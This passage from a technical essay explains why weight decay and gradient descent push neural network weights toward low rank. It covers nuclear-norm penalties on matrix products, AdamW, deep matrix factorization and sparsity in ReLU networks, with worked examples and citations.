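The two losses also converge exponentially if A and B stay bounded, because the gap between ‖ABᵀ‖_* and ½(‖A‖² + ‖B‖²) is at most the square root of the nuclear norm of AᵀA − BᵀB, times the average of the nuclear norms of A and B. Under gradient flow, A and B stay bounded whenever the loss is bounded below, as most common losses are. Kobayashi and colleagues give −‖ABᵀ‖² as an artificial loss for which A and B can grow without limit.

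In plain SGD with learning rate μ, the imbalance falls by a factor of e about every 1/(2μλ) steps, or every 10,000 steps for μ = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005. Balance turns the L2 penalty into a nuclear norm penalty, which may need many more steps to shrink the weak singular values. Balance alone does not imply low rank. For example, two identity matrices are balanced, but their product has full rank.

### A worked example

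The nuclear norm penalty explains the threshold in the earlier example, where the target map has singular values 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. The network is linear, f(x) = ABᵀx, and its inputs satisfy XXᵀ = I, where the columns of X are the training inputs. The loss is

½‖Y − ABᵀX‖² + (λ/2)(‖A‖² + ‖B‖²),

where Y holds the target outputs. Once the factors are balanced, the problem separates into one for each singular value. For a target s, the learned value p minimizes ½(s − p)² + λp with p ≥ 0. The derivative is p − s + λ, so the minimum is at p = s − λ if s is above λ and at p = 0 otherwise.

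If a single matrix replaces the product, then by the earlier one-layer formula each learned value is s/(1 + λ). The results for λ = 0.4 are below.

| Target singular value | Product of two matrices | Single matrix |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.14 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.29 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.43 |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.71 |
| Rank | 3 | 5 |

Both columns use the same data and penalty strength, and both kinds of network can represent the target exactly, so the ranks differ only because the networks store the map differently. The threshold depends on the ½ before the squared error. Kobayashi and colleagues omit the ½ from the loss they give for their own simulation of these five targets, which halves the threshold to λ/2. At λ = 0.4, four of the five values would survive.

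The dropped values shrink to zero gradually. For balanced factors already aligned with the target, gradient flow gives dp/dt = 2p(s − λ − p). The learned value for the target 0.2 decays at least as fast as e^(−0.4t). But the target 0.4 equals the threshold, so its learned value shrinks only as about 1/(2t). Counting singular values above 0.001 of the largest would give rank 4 until t is about 830, long after the other values have settled. A rank measured partway through training can therefore exceed the rank at the minimum, especially if several directions lie close to the threshold.

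The single-matrix column shows that a matrix under an L2 penalty keeps all five directions at every λ, so the penalty alone can't be the whole explanation for low rank. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) gives a common explanation based on this penalty, which equals λ times the sum of the matrix's squared singular values. It suggests that a network can reduce this sum by lowering the rank while preserving the top singular values. The paper's experiments fit the product mechanism better. Higher weight decay reduced rank more, and too much of it made the norm of the weights collapse completely. Similarly, the product in the worked example becomes exactly zero once λ reaches 1, the largest target, while the single matrix never does. The paper's networks have many layers, so their weights do multiply one another, although with nonlinear functions in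 between.

### Products of more than two matrices

Longer products have a stronger bias toward low rank. Dai, Karzand and Srebro (2021), in *Representation Costs of Linear Neural Networks*, calculate the smallest sum of squared weights with which a linear network of L layers can compute a given map. If every layer is at least as wide as the smaller of the input and output dimensions, the minimum is

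L(σ₁^(2/L) + σ₂^(2/L) + ⋯),

where σ₁, σ₂, … are the non-zero singular values of the map. Minimizing this sum is equivalent to minimizing a quantity that mathematicians call the Schatten 2/L quasi-norm, which is the sum in brackets raised to the power L/2. With two layers, the formula gives twice the nuclear norm, as before. As L grows, each term σ^(2/L) approaches 1 however large or small σ is, so the sum in brackets approaches the rank itself.

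Adding layers can change which solution weight decay favors. In the earlier example of a 2-by-2 table with known entries 1, 2 and 2, a weak penalty on a product of two matrices leads to a fourth entry of 1, which gives a rank-2 table (singular values 3 and 1). A fourth entry of 4 would give a rank-1 table (singular value 5). For a product of three matrices, the minimum penalty is 3 × 5^(2/3), or 8.8, for the rank-1 table and 3 × (3^(2/3) + 1), or 9.2, for the rank-2 table. A fourth entry of 4 now gives the lowest penalty of any value, so the additional linear layer changes the model's answer from 1 to 4 on the same data.

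The difference comes from the slope of the penalty. If the penalty is λ/2 times the sum of all squared weights, its slope at a singular value σ is λσ for a single matrix, λ for a product of two and λ/σ^(1/3) for a product of three. With three or more matrices, the slope grows without limit as σ approaches zero, so zero is a local minimum for every singular value, however useful its direction would be. But large singular values shrink less than in a product of two matrices. In the five-value example with λ = 0.1, the best product of two matrices keeps all five directions, at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The best product of three drops the target 0.2, learns 0.4 as about 0.24 and learns 1 as about 0.9.

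A direction that disappears from a product of weight matrices is hard to recover. With three factors, the gradient of the loss with respect to each one contains the product of the other two. If all three are small, that product is much smaller still, while decay shrinks each factor in proportion to its size, so decay outweighs the gradient. This may be relevant to a finding in Wang and Jacot's 2023 paper on deep linear networks, subtitled "One-way jumps from high to low rank". As Kobayashi and colleagues summarize it, SGD strengthened the low-rank bias of L2 regularization when such networks learned to fill in missing matrix entries. Gradient noise can reduce a weak direction to zero, and near zero the gradient of the loss is too small to restore it.

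Practical networks rarely multiply three weight matrices in a row without a nonlinearity between them, and many have skip connections. Dai and colleagues analyse linear networks that sum several paths of different lengths. For maps with very small weights, the minimum sum of squared weights approaches that of the shortest path, and for maps with very large weights it approaches that of the longest. If the shortest path is a single matrix, the penalty on small maps therefore resembles the sum of squared singular values, which has no bias toward low rank.

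Deep networks with ReLU between the layers need separate theorems. Galanti and colleagues cite one by Timor, Vardi and Shamir, who found that the top layers of a sufficiently deep ReLU network have low rank if its weights are the smallest that fit the data. This result describes the global minimum, which training may not reach. An L2 penalty also acts on each ReLU neuron's incoming and outgoing weights much as it does on two multiplied matrices, so it can turn off whole neurons.

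### What changes with AdamW

The exact results above are for L2 regularization, but engineers usually train transformers with AdamW. Adam divides each entry of the gradient by a running estimate of that entry's size. With this scaling, the terms with G no longer cancel in the equation for the imbalance, so the proof that the imbalance shrinks exponentially no longer applies.

Kobayashi and colleagues recover part of this result for a simpler optimizer, SGD with momentum (a running average of past gradients), gradient noise and decoupled weight decay. The imbalance still decays exponentially at first, but then levels off at a value that depends on the size of the gradients and the noise. This optimizer lacks Adam's division, so their result covers only some of what AdamW does.

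They also ask where AdamW would stop if it converged completely. Adam adds a tiny constant c to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. At a point where nothing changes any more, each weight w and its gradient g satisfy

λw = −g/(|g| + c).

If λ|w| is much smaller than 1, this becomes g ≈ −cλw, which is the stationary condition for L2 regularization with strength cλ. The low-rank results then hold at that stationary point. In a two-parameter test, Kobayashi and colleagues confirmed that AdamW and Adam with the corresponding L2 penalty ended at the same point.

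But the corresponding penalty is too weak to explain a noticeable loss of rank in a real model. The language models used c = 10⁻⁸, so a decay of λ = 0.1 corresponds to an L2 strength of only 10⁻⁹, which would remove almost nothing.

A more realistic approximation accounts for the fluctuating gradients of mini-batch training, which keep the denominator near the typical gradient size r of each weight instead of letting it shrink to c. Decay and the average gradient g then cancel when g ≈ −λrw, which corresponds to an L2 penalty of strength λr. If r takes one value throughout A and another throughout B, the same algebra gives a nuclear norm penalty on the product, with strength λ√(r_A r_B), but the two factors end with unequal norms. If r varies from entry to entry, the equivalence holds only roughly. In the transformers that Kobayashi and colleagues trained with AdamW, the factors approached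 balance, and did so faster under stronger decay.

The theorem also doesn't cover the product W_QK in models that encode position by rotating queries and keys, because the attention scores then depend on more than that product. It still covers W_VP.

### Weights as a sum of recent updates

The nuclear norm argument applies only when the network multiplies two matrices together. Galanti and colleagues derive a low-rank bias for any single weight matrix in a network trained by SGD with an L2 penalty. Their argument has three steps.

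In a fully connected layer, the gradient for one training example is the matrix gxᵀ described earlier, which has rank at most 1. A convolutional layer applies the same matrix to many patches of an image, and a transformer layer applies the same matrix to many tokens. If a layer acts on m input vectors per example, the gradient for one example is a sum of m such terms and has rank at most m. A batch of B examples therefore gives an update of rank at most mB.

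Next, they write out n steps of SGD in a row. With the usual L2 penalty, each step multiplies the current matrix by 1 − 2μλ and subtracts μ times the batch gradient. Repeating this gives

W_T = (1 − 2μλ)ⁿ W_{T−n} − μ[∇L_{T−1} + (1 − 2μλ)∇L_{T−2} + ⋯ + (1 − 2μλ)ⁿ⁻¹∇L_{T−n}],

where T counts the steps. The expression in square brackets is a sum of n updates, so its rank is at most mBn. Everything older sits in the first term, which shrinks exponentially as n grows.

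It remains to choose n. Galanti and colleagues assume that the ratio of the matrix's norms at successive steps approaches 1, and in their experiments the ratio between successive epochs (passes through the training set) did so. Late in training, the norm n steps ago is then at most twice the current norm. Relative to the current norm, the old term has size at most 2(1 − 2μλ)ⁿ. This falls below a chosen tolerance ε once n reaches log(2/ε)/(2μλ), using the natural logarithm. Up to rounding, W_T is therefore within a relative distance ε of a matrix with rank at most

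mB log(2/ε)/(2μλ).

The bound doesn't depend on the width of the layer, the initial weights or the data. It falls with smaller batches, higher learning rates and stronger decay. It becomes infinite at λ = 0, because without decay the contributions of earlier SGD updates don't shrink.

At ordinary settings, however, the bound is far too large to be informative. For a fully connected layer with B = 128, μ = 0.1, λ = 0.0005 and ε = 0.01, the number of steps is 5.3/0.0001, or about 53,000. Multiplying by 128 gives a maximum rank of about 6.8 million, while real layers have a few thousand rows and columns. On a training set of 50,000 images, 53,000 steps amount to about 135 epochs, so the "recent" updates include each image's contribution about 135 times. The bound counts each contribution as a new direction, although many of them must overlap.

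Galanti and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is loose and test it in a favourable case, a network with layers of width 10,000 trained on CIFAR-10 with B = 6, μ = 0.1 and λ = 0.008. At ε = 0.01, the bound is still about 19,900, nearly twice the width. They report that it drops below 10,000 for any ε of at least 0.3, and at ε = 0.3 the formula gives about 7,100. But by the quarter-circle law, even a random 10,000-by-10,000 matrix is within 30% of a matrix of rank about 5,300, measured by the Frobenius norm, so the theorem guarantees less here than random weights already provide.

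The argument also depends on SGD. Adam divides the entries of an update by different numbers, which generally turns a low-rank matrix into a full-rank one. A sum of a few recent Adam updates therefore may not have low rank, so the bound doesn't apply to AdamW.

### Sweeps with ResNet-18

Galanti and colleagues tested whether the actual rank, like the loose upper bound, falls with smaller batches, higher learning rates and stronger weight decay. They trained ResNet-18, a convolutional image classifier with skip connections, on CIFAR-10 using SGD without momentum. In each series of runs, they varied only one setting. They measured each layer's rank with their threshold count and averaged the results over the layers.

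All three changes lowered the average rank. Without weight decay, batch size barely affected the rank. The pattern also appeared in multilayer perceptrons, another convolutional network (VGG-16), and a small Vision Transformer, all trained with SGD. Stronger weight decay also lowered the rank in a perceptron trained with momentum.

These results show that the optimizer's settings affect rank when the task stays the same. They are weaker evidence that low-rank updates are the reason, because all three changes also erase more of the initial random weights. The learning rate and decay strength set how much each step shrinks the weights, and smaller batches mean more steps in the 500 epochs that each run lasted. One of the batch-size series used μ = 0.005 and λ = 0.006, with the learning rate cut tenfold after 60, 100 and 200 epochs. On this schedule, a run with batches of 128 would shrink the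 initial weights to about 22% of their size, and a run with batches of 8 would shrink them to less than a ten-billionth. At 22% of their size, the initial weights can easily keep every singular value above the 0.001 cutoff. The measured rank could therefore fall with smaller batches even if the updates had full rank. Comparing batch sizes over equal numbers of steps would show how much of the effect remains.

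Galanti and colleagues also found that the singular values generally fall into a large group and a small group, and that the number in each group hardly depends on the batch size. Smaller batches made the large values larger and the small ones smaller, so the change in the threshold count may reflect small values crossing the cutoff while the number of large values stays about the same. If so, something other than the batch size, perhaps the task or the architecture, determines how many large values there are.

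Galanti and colleagues also compared rank with generalization by varying the batch size, with λ and μ fixed at values for which every model fitted the training set perfectly. Test accuracy rose steadily as the batches became smaller and the ranks lower. But they describe the effect of the low-rank bias on generalization as marginal, and conclude that low rank is not crucial for good performance. Batch size also changes the noise in the gradients and the number of steps, so we can't tell from this comparison whether lower rank caused even the small improvement.

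### The rank-two theorem

Chen, Yi and Yang (2024), in *Towards Better Generalization*, derive a much smaller rank from a stronger assumption. They study a network with one hidden layer and a single output,

f(x) = u·ReLU(Vx + b),

which SGD trains with a squared-error loss and an L2 penalty. Their theorem says that if the gradient with respect to V is zero for every possible batch of a fixed size B, where B is at least 2 and smaller than the training set, then V has rank at most 2.

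The proof compares two batches that differ in only one example. Both have zero gradient, so subtracting one gradient from the other shows that the two differing examples contribute equally. This holds for any two examples, so every example contributes the same matrix R. As in the previous argument, the gradient for a single example has rank at most 1, so R does too. With the ordinary penalty (λ/2)‖V‖², a zero gradient then requires λV = −R, so V has rank at most 1. The "two" in the theorem comes from an unusual variant in which the strength of the decay differs between examples.

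This assumption is more restrictive than it looks. Each row of an example's gradient is a multiple of its input x, so the examples can all contribute the same non-zero matrix only if all the training inputs are multiples of a single vector. For any other dataset, R and V must both be zero. With ordinary data, the exact theorem therefore applies only to a network whose first-layer weights are all zero.

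Chen and colleagues recognize that SGD doesn't reach zero gradient on every batch, so they prove an approximate version. If no batch gradient has a Frobenius norm above some limit, then V lies within 2B/λ times that limit of a rank-one matrix. How tight this bound is depends on the size of the gradients. In their experiment on California house prices, with 8 input features, 8,192 hidden neurons and B = 16, most gradient norms in the last epoch were below 2, and the largest was just under 12. The theorem then allows a distance of up to about 384 even for λ = 1, the strongest decay they tried, and nearly four million for λ = 0.0001. For comparison, they note that a random matrix of the same shape, with entries of standard deviation 0.1, has a norm of only about 26.

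The measured ranks fell sharply as the weight decay strength λ increased. On the housing data, the stable rank of V was close to 1 for λ = 0.1 and λ = 1, but V had almost full rank for λ = 0.01 and below. On MNIST, the stable rank fell from 600 to about 1 as λ rose from 0.00001 to 1. On the housing data, stronger decay also increased the training error, so the low-rank networks computed a different function from the others.

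The loss of the initial weights could explain where the change in rank occurs. The housing runs used 1,800 training examples and 5,000 epochs, with a learning rate that started at 0.0001 and fell by 5% every 200 epochs. Over a full run, decay removes only 0.3% of the initial weights at λ = 0.0001, 28% at λ = 0.01, and 96% at λ = 0.1. V had almost full rank in exactly the runs where most of its random initial matrix remained. The approximate theorem depends on λ and the size of the gradients but not directly on the length of training, so a longer run could separate the two explanations. With ten times as many steps at the same learning rates, λ = 0.01 would erase as much of the initial matrix as λ = 0.1 did in the original run. If the stable rank then also fell to about 1, the high rank in the shorter run would have come mainly from initial weights that decay hadn't yet removed.

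## Low rank from gradient descent without weight decay

At λ = 0, nothing penalizes the weights and old updates don't fade, so neither of the mechanisms described so far can lower the rank, but networks can still end up with low-rank weights. When a network multiplies weight matrices together, gradient descent increases the large singular values of the product faster than the small ones. If training starts from small weights, a direction that matters little for the loss can stay near zero for a long time, or permanently if the rest of the network fits the data without it. Training without weight decay therefore still has a bias toward low rank, which depends on the initial weights, the number of layers and the length of training.

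### The nuclear norm conjecture

Researchers have mostly studied this bias in matrix factorization, where a product of matrices has to match a few measurements of an unknown matrix, such as some of its entries. In *Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization*, Gunasekar, Woodworth and colleagues (2017) wrote the unknown matrix as X = UUᵀ, with U square so that X could have any rank. They compared two ways of fitting the same measurements. Gradient descent on the entries of X, starting from zero, ends at the solution with the smallest Frobenius norm, which puts zeros in any missing entries. They also ran gradient descent on U. In one test, the unknown matrix was 50 by 50 with rank 2, and there were 300 measurements for its 1,275 free entries. Infinitely many matrices fit the measurements, but gradient descent on U, with small initial weights, small steps and no penalty, converged to a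 matrix close to the true one.

The solutions also had nearly the smallest possible nuclear norm. Gunasekar and colleagues conjectured that, as the step size and initial weights approach zero, gradient descent on U always reaches the solution with the smallest nuclear norm. They proved this when the measurement matrices commute (multiplying any two in either order gives the same result) and U starts as a small multiple of the identity.

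A weak L2 penalty on two factors selects the same solution. Later work refuted the conjecture. If it were true in general, a two-factor model trained from tiny weights would reach the same answer with weak weight decay or none, and comparing the two runs would not show where the low rank came from.

### How fast a singular value grows

To see how the number of layers affects growth, suppose that N equal weights w multiply to give σ = wᴺ, and let g be the rate at which the loss falls as σ increases. Under gradient flow, each weight grows at the rate g·wᴺ⁻¹, so the product grows at the rate

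dσ/dt = N wᴺ⁻¹ · g wᴺ⁻¹ = N g σ^(2 − 2/N).

*Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization* (Arora, Hu and colleagues, 2019) proves that, under gradient flow, each singular value σ of a product of N matrices follows dσ/dt = N σ^(2 − 2/N) g if the factors start out balanced, where g measures how strongly the loss favours increasing σ.

For a single matrix, the exponent is zero, so the size of σ doesn't affect its growth rate. With two factors, a singular value of 0.001 grows a thousand times more slowly than a singular value of 1 for the same g, and with three factors, ten thousand times more slowly. The balance condition holds approximately throughout training when all the weights start near zero, because the imbalance starts small and stays constant without weight decay.

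### A rank-two task that looks rank one

Suppose a product of two matrices has to learn a map with singular values 1 and 0.1, and the loss is half the squared error. For a target s, the pull g is s − σ, which gives

dσ/dt = 2σ(s − σ).

This is the equation from the earlier example with λ = 0. Li, Luo and Lyu (2020), in *Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization*, give its solution for a starting value α:

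σ(t) = αs / (α + (s − α)e^(−2st)).

If both singular values start at 0.001, the larger one gets halfway to its target at about t = 3.5, and the smaller one at about t = 23. At t = 10, the larger one equals 1 to five decimal places, while the smaller one is still about 0.007. The effective rank is then 1.04, compared with 1.36 for the target map. Training stopped there would give an almost rank-one solution to a rank-two task. This would be hard to detect from the loss, which has already fallen by more than 99%. By t = 40, the smaller singular value has reached 0.097.

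With a starting value of 0.05, the smaller singular value is already 0.088 at t = 10, and the effective rank is 1.32. The data, the loss and the training time are the same, so the initial weights alone account for the difference. Each tenfold reduction in the starting value delays the singular value with target 1 by about 1.2 units of time and the one with target 0.1 by about 11.5, so the gap between them widens.

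More layers make the separation sharper. Suppose the targets are 1 and 0.9, and both singular values of the product start at one millionth. When the one with target 1 reaches 0.5, the other is at about 0.2 in a product of two matrices, but only about 0.0008 in a product of three. Li and colleagues find that the low-rank bias of deeper products depends much less on the size of the initial weights, so it is more likely to appear at the scales engineers use.

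In this example the training data determine the whole map, so the low rank is temporary, whereas weight decay with λ above 0.1 would remove the smaller direction permanently. If several maps fit the data, however, gradient descent may reach zero loss before the weaker directions have grown. The gradient is then zero, so the low rank remains however long training continues.

### When low rank and low norm conflict

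Arora and colleagues tested the nuclear norm conjecture by completing random 100-by-100 matrices of rank 5 and rank 10. With enough observed entries, products of two, three and four matrices all recovered the true matrix, which was also the solution with the smallest nuclear norm. With fewer entries, the learned products had a lower effective rank than the minimum-norm solution but a higher nuclear norm, and the difference was larger for products of three matrices than for products of two.

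Razin and Cohen (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, constructed a case where minimizing the nuclear norm conflicts with minimizing the effective rank. The task is to complete a 2-by-2 matrix with rows (x, 1) and (1, 0), where x is missing. Its determinant is −1 for every x, so its two singular values always multiply to 1. At x = 0, both equal 1. At x = 10, they are about 10.1 and 0.1, and the effective rank is 1.06. Moving x further from zero therefore raises the nuclear norm without limit and lowers the effective rank towards 1.

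Gradient flow on balanced factors can't change the sign of the product's determinant, because the product's singular values shrink no faster than in proportion to their size and so never reach zero in finite time. If the determinant starts positive, which has probability one half for common random initializations, it stays positive while the known entries approach their targets. The product of x and the entry whose target is 0 must then stay larger than the product of the other two entries, which approaches 1. As the loss approaches zero, the absolute value of x therefore grows without limit, and so does every norm of the matrix. For example, when all three known entries are within 0.01 of their targets, the absolute value of x is more than 0.99²/0.01, or about 98.

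The effect also occurs when the known entry is 0.01 instead of 0. A positive determinant then requires x to end at 100 or more, while the nuclear norm is smallest at x = 0.01. Razin and Cohen prove a general version of this and conclude that lower rank describes the bias better than lower norm does.

An L2 penalty on two factors has the opposite effect in this example. For a weak penalty, the minimum is at x = 0, where the singular values are equal and the effective rank is 2. A run without weight decay can therefore have a lower effective rank than the best penalized solution, so we can't assume that removing weight decay raises the rank.

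### Adding one direction at a time

Li and colleagues show more generally that, under some assumptions, gradient flow on a product of two factors with tiny initial weights follows the same path as an algorithm they call Greedy Low-Rank Learning. The algorithm first looks for the best rank-one matrix. If that isn't a global minimum of the loss, it adds a small component in the direction that lowers the loss fastest and trains again with rank two, and so on until it reaches a global minimum.

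When the weights are near zero, the gradient is almost constant. Gradient flow then acts on them much like repeatedly multiplying a vector by a matrix, which lines the vector up with the matrix's strongest direction. This direction grows exponentially faster than the others and reaches a useful size while they are still negligible. Training then fits the data with that direction before the next one becomes important.

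The greedy account and the nuclear norm conjecture imply different fourth entries for the earlier table with known entries 1, 2 and 2. The only rank-one table that fits has a fourth entry of 4. The greedy algorithm finds it in the first phase and stops because the loss is zero. A product of two matrices, trained without weight decay from sufficiently small weights, should therefore have a fourth entry near 4 and one singular value of about 5. The nuclear norm conjecture implies a fourth entry of 1, as does training the same two matrices with a weak L2 penalty, and the singular values are then 3 and 1. Li and colleagues formally refuted the conjecture with a different counterexample.

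Greedy growth is only a heuristic for finding low rank, because each phase continues from the previous result instead of searching all matrices of the new rank. Arora and colleagues give an example with three or more factors that start as a small multiple of the identity. Gradient flow leads to a matrix with singular values 1 and 1, although a rank-one matrix with a singular value of 2 also fits the measurements. Both have a nuclear norm of 2. But with three factors, weight decay penalizes the sum of σ^(2/3), which is 2 for the rank-two matrix and about 1.6 for the rank-one matrix. Weight decay therefore favours the lower rank here, while gradient flow does not. The reverse happened in the 2-by-2 table. So the implicit bias of gradient descent is not just a weak form of the weight decay penalty, even in linear networks.

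### Low rank while the weights grow

Much of the theory of matrix factorization assumes that the weights stay bounded, but in Razin and Cohen's example they don't. Hou, Sra and Yurtsever (2025), in *Implicit Bias in Matrix Factorization and its Explicit Realization*, argue that low rank arises because some directions grow much faster than others. The matrix then aligns with those directions, even if its total size increases forever.

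They tested this idea by writing the unknown matrix as X = UDUᵀ, where D is diagonal and the Frobenius norm of U can't exceed a fixed limit. D can grow freely, so the limit on U doesn't restrict X. The task was to recover a 100-by-100 matrix of rank 3 from 900 of its entries. After a million steps, the standard factorization gave a matrix of only approximately low rank, whose singular values fell off faster when the initial weights were smaller. The new factorization reached exactly rank 3 (up to numerical precision) for every size of initial weights they tried. The step size had no clear effect on the singular values with either factorization.

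Hou and colleagues also prove that both factorizations have the same stationary matrices X, so the difference in rank must come from the path that training takes. Ordinary gradient descent on the standard factorization does not reliably produce low rank. In a test that reconstructed a microscope image of a blood cell, where the correct matrix has rank 1, it left many sizeable singular values after 10,000 steps and produced a badly corrupted image.

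### ReLU networks

The growth equation relies on multiplying matrices directly, and a ReLU between them can remove the bias toward low rank. In *Implicit Regularization Towards Rank Minimization in ReLU Networks*, Timor, Vardi and Shamir (2022) study a network with two inputs, two hidden ReLU neurons and two outputs, trained on two examples. The input and target vectors all have length 1. The two input vectors are between 90 and 180 degrees apart, and the two target vectors point along different lines.

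A first layer of rank 1 can fit this data, provided the two neurons' weight vectors point in opposite directions, so that each neuron responds to only one example. But Timor and colleagues prove that if gradient flow starts from small enough weights and reaches zero loss, the first layer has rank 2. They also prove that, with a probability that depends on the angle, the layer isn't close to rank 1 by any reasonable measure. If the inputs are random points on a circle, the condition on the angle holds half the time.

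This may be because a ReLU neuron receives a gradient only from examples that activate it, and each such gradient is a multiple of the input. The two inputs are more than 90 degrees apart, so a neuron whose weights point along one is inactive for the other. Each neuron that starts near zero can therefore grow along one of the inputs. If the inputs aren't parallel, the resulting matrix has rank 2, the number of input directions, although a matrix of lower rank could solve the task.

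Timor and colleagues also have positive results for deeper ReLU networks, but only one applies without weight decay. Their result for squared error requires the smallest weights that fit the data, and gradient flow isn't known to find these without a penalty. In two-class problems with losses such as the logistic loss, however, gradient flow tends to increase the margin even at λ = 0, and Timor and colleagues prove that sufficiently deep networks have low rank when the margin is at its maximum. The conclusion therefore depends on the loss as well as the architecture, and it describes a limit that training may be far from reaching.

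### Low-rank gradients

A gradient can have low rank even when the final weights don't. Sonthalia, Murray and Montúfar (2025), in *Low Rank Gradients and Where to Find Them*, analyze one gradient step in a network with one hidden layer and one output, f(x) = γ a·φ(Wx), where γ is a fixed scale, a holds the output weights and φ is the nonlinear function. At λ = 0, the gradient for the first layer is

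G = γ Xᵀ[(raᵀ) ∘ φ′(XWᵀ)],

where the rows of X are the training inputs, r measures the error on each example, φ′ is the slope of φ, and ∘ multiplies matching entries.

If φ were linear with slope 1, the last factor would be all ones and the gradient would be γ(Xᵀr)aᵀ, which has rank 1 regardless of the number of examples. With ten outputs, the same calculation would allow a rank of up to 10. A nonlinear φ has different slopes for different neurons and examples, which adds many directions to the gradient. Sonthalia and colleagues prove that the gradient's components in most of these directions stay small for typical random data, but that one can become large if the inputs vary much more in one direction than in the others.

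In the simulations, G was a 1000-by-1250 matrix calculated from 750 examples, so its rank could be as high as 750. One singular value stood out when the standard deviation of the inputs along the special direction was about 2.5 times that along the others, and two stood out when it was about 12 times as large. Compared with smoother activation functions, ReLU weakened the part of the gradient that comes from the errors and the ordinary variation in the inputs. Strong components can therefore arise without weight decay, and their number and direction depend on the input data and the network's design.

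This explains low rank better than the bound of Galanti and colleagues, which counts every example in a batch as a possible new direction. But the explanation covers only one step at a time. If the strong directions change during training, a sum of thousands of rank-two gradients can have full rank. The theorem for moderate variation also assumes that the weights are independent of the inputs, which is reasonable at the start of training but not later.

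### Gradual rank increase in transformers

Boix-Adserà, Littwin and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn through gradual rank increase*, extend the idea of growth in stages to attention. Their theoretical model trains only the query, key, value and output matrices of each head, all of which are diagonal. Each diagonal entry of the query-key product W_QK or the value-output product W_VP is then the product of two weights, so small entries grow slowly, as in matrix factorization. They prove that gradient flow without weight decay, started from very small weights, alternates between long plateaus in the loss and short drops. At each drop, at most one head gains one rank in one of its two products. The length of a plateau is proportional to ln(1/α), where α is the size of the initial weights.

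The proof needs several assumptions besides diagonal matrices. It excludes ReLU and losses such as cross-entropy, for which the weights may grow forever. Boix-Adserà and colleagues therefore also trained ordinary Vision Transformers on image datasets and GPT-2 on Wikipedia text, with Adam and the cross-entropy loss. They measured the difference between each attention product and its initial value. The stable rank of this difference rose gradually during training but stayed low compared with that of the initial matrix. For a Vision Transformer on CIFAR-10, smaller initial weights gave a lower final stable rank. These results suggest that the initial weights play a role, but the team didn't test how much weight decay contributes.

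Training can change the weights by a low-rank matrix without making the weights themselves low-rank. The heads in the CIFAR-10 experiment had size 128, so W_QK started with rank 128. If training added a change of rank 5, the final product would still have rank at least 123. Boix-Adserà and colleagues note that this is consistent with Yu and Wu's report that the weights of trained transformers are not low-rank.

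Balzano and colleagues show the same pattern in a multilayer perceptron, a convolutional network and a Vision Transformer. In the second-to-last layer of each, training changed the weights substantially along only a few directions. But they say the theory of how low rank emerges during training is almost entirely limited to networks without nonlinear functions. The evidence that gradient descent produces low-rank changes in practical networks is mostly experimental.

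### Reading a run with λ = 0

In a regularizer ablation, the run at λ = 0 can have low rank even if the task does not require it, although this run is commonly treated as what the task alone produces. The example with targets 1 and 0.1 shows this. The table gives the smaller singular value for two starting values, with and without a penalty of (λ/2)(‖A‖² + ‖B‖²).

| λ | Starting value | At t = 10 | At t = 40 |
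|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.007 | 0.097 |
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.088 | 0.100 |
| 0.2 | 0.001 | 0.0001 | 0.0000003 |
| 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.00001 |

At t = 10, the run without weight decay from the smaller initialization and the run with weight decay from the larger one are hard to tell apart because both look nearly rank one. However, the weaker direction is still growing in the first run and shrinking toward zero in the second. The difference is clear after training for four times as long.

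More training helps only when adding the missing direction would still lower the loss. In the table with entries 1, 2 and 2, very small initial weights lead to a rank-one solution with zero loss, so further training changes nothing. Repeating the run at λ = 0 with larger initial weights is then more informative. If the rank rises while the fit stays perfect, the task did not require the low rank. If the rank doesn't rise, another bias could still be responsible, such as the effect of mini-batch noise that Beneventano and colleagues found.

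A high rank at λ = 0 is also ambiguous. With ordinary initial weights, most of the measured rank can come from the random starting matrix, even if everything the network has learned lies in a few directions. In a run without weight decay, subtracting the initial weights isolates the learned change, because the initial matrix is still there at full size. Strong weight decay shrinks the initial matrix, so subtracting the original distorts the result, as may have happened in Xu's experiment, and the rank of the final weights is the better measure. An ablation that reports only final ranks can therefore show a large drop as λ increases, even if the learned change had low rank at every λ.

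## How a penalty on squared weights can produce sparsity

An L2 penalty on a single weight shrinks it but never sets it to zero. A lasso penalty, λ|w|, does produce zeros because its slope stays the same all the way down to zero, as does the slope of the nuclear norm penalty on singular values. ReLU networks trained with an L2 penalty can still end up with many neurons that contribute nothing to the output, because a neuron's effect depends on the product of its incoming and outgoing weights, and squared penalties on two factors act like a lasso penalty on their product. When the factors are matrices, the squared penalties act like a nuclear norm penalty on their product.

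### The penalty on a ReLU neuron

A neuron with incoming weights w and outgoing weight a adds a·ReLU(w·x) to the network's output. Multiplying w by a positive number c and dividing a by c leaves this contribution unchanged, because ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z). The penalty does change, to

½(c²‖w‖² + a²/c²) ≥ |a|‖w‖.

The two sides are equal when c² = |a|/‖w‖, which makes the incoming and outgoing weights equal in norm. For example, a neuron with w = (3, 4) and a = 0.2 has a penalty of 12.52. Dividing w by 5 and multiplying a by 5 leaves the function unchanged and lowers the penalty to 1, the smallest value that rescaling can reach.

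*In Search of the Real Inductive Bias* (Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro, 2014) uses this to prove that, in networks with one hidden layer, an L2 penalty on both layers is equivalent to limiting each neuron's incoming weights to length 1 and putting a lasso penalty on the outgoing weights. If the network has several outputs, each neuron's outgoing weight a becomes a vector, and the penalty becomes the sum of the lengths ‖a‖ over all neurons. This is the group lasso, which sets all of a neuron's outgoing weights to zero together.

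*Deep Learning Meets Sparse Regularization* (Parhi and Nowak, 2023) extends the balance condition to deep networks of any architecture. At a global minimum of the penalized loss, the incoming and outgoing weight vectors of every ReLU neuron have the same norm, so if one is zero, the other is too. *PathProx* (2022) proposes a training algorithm that uses this relationship.

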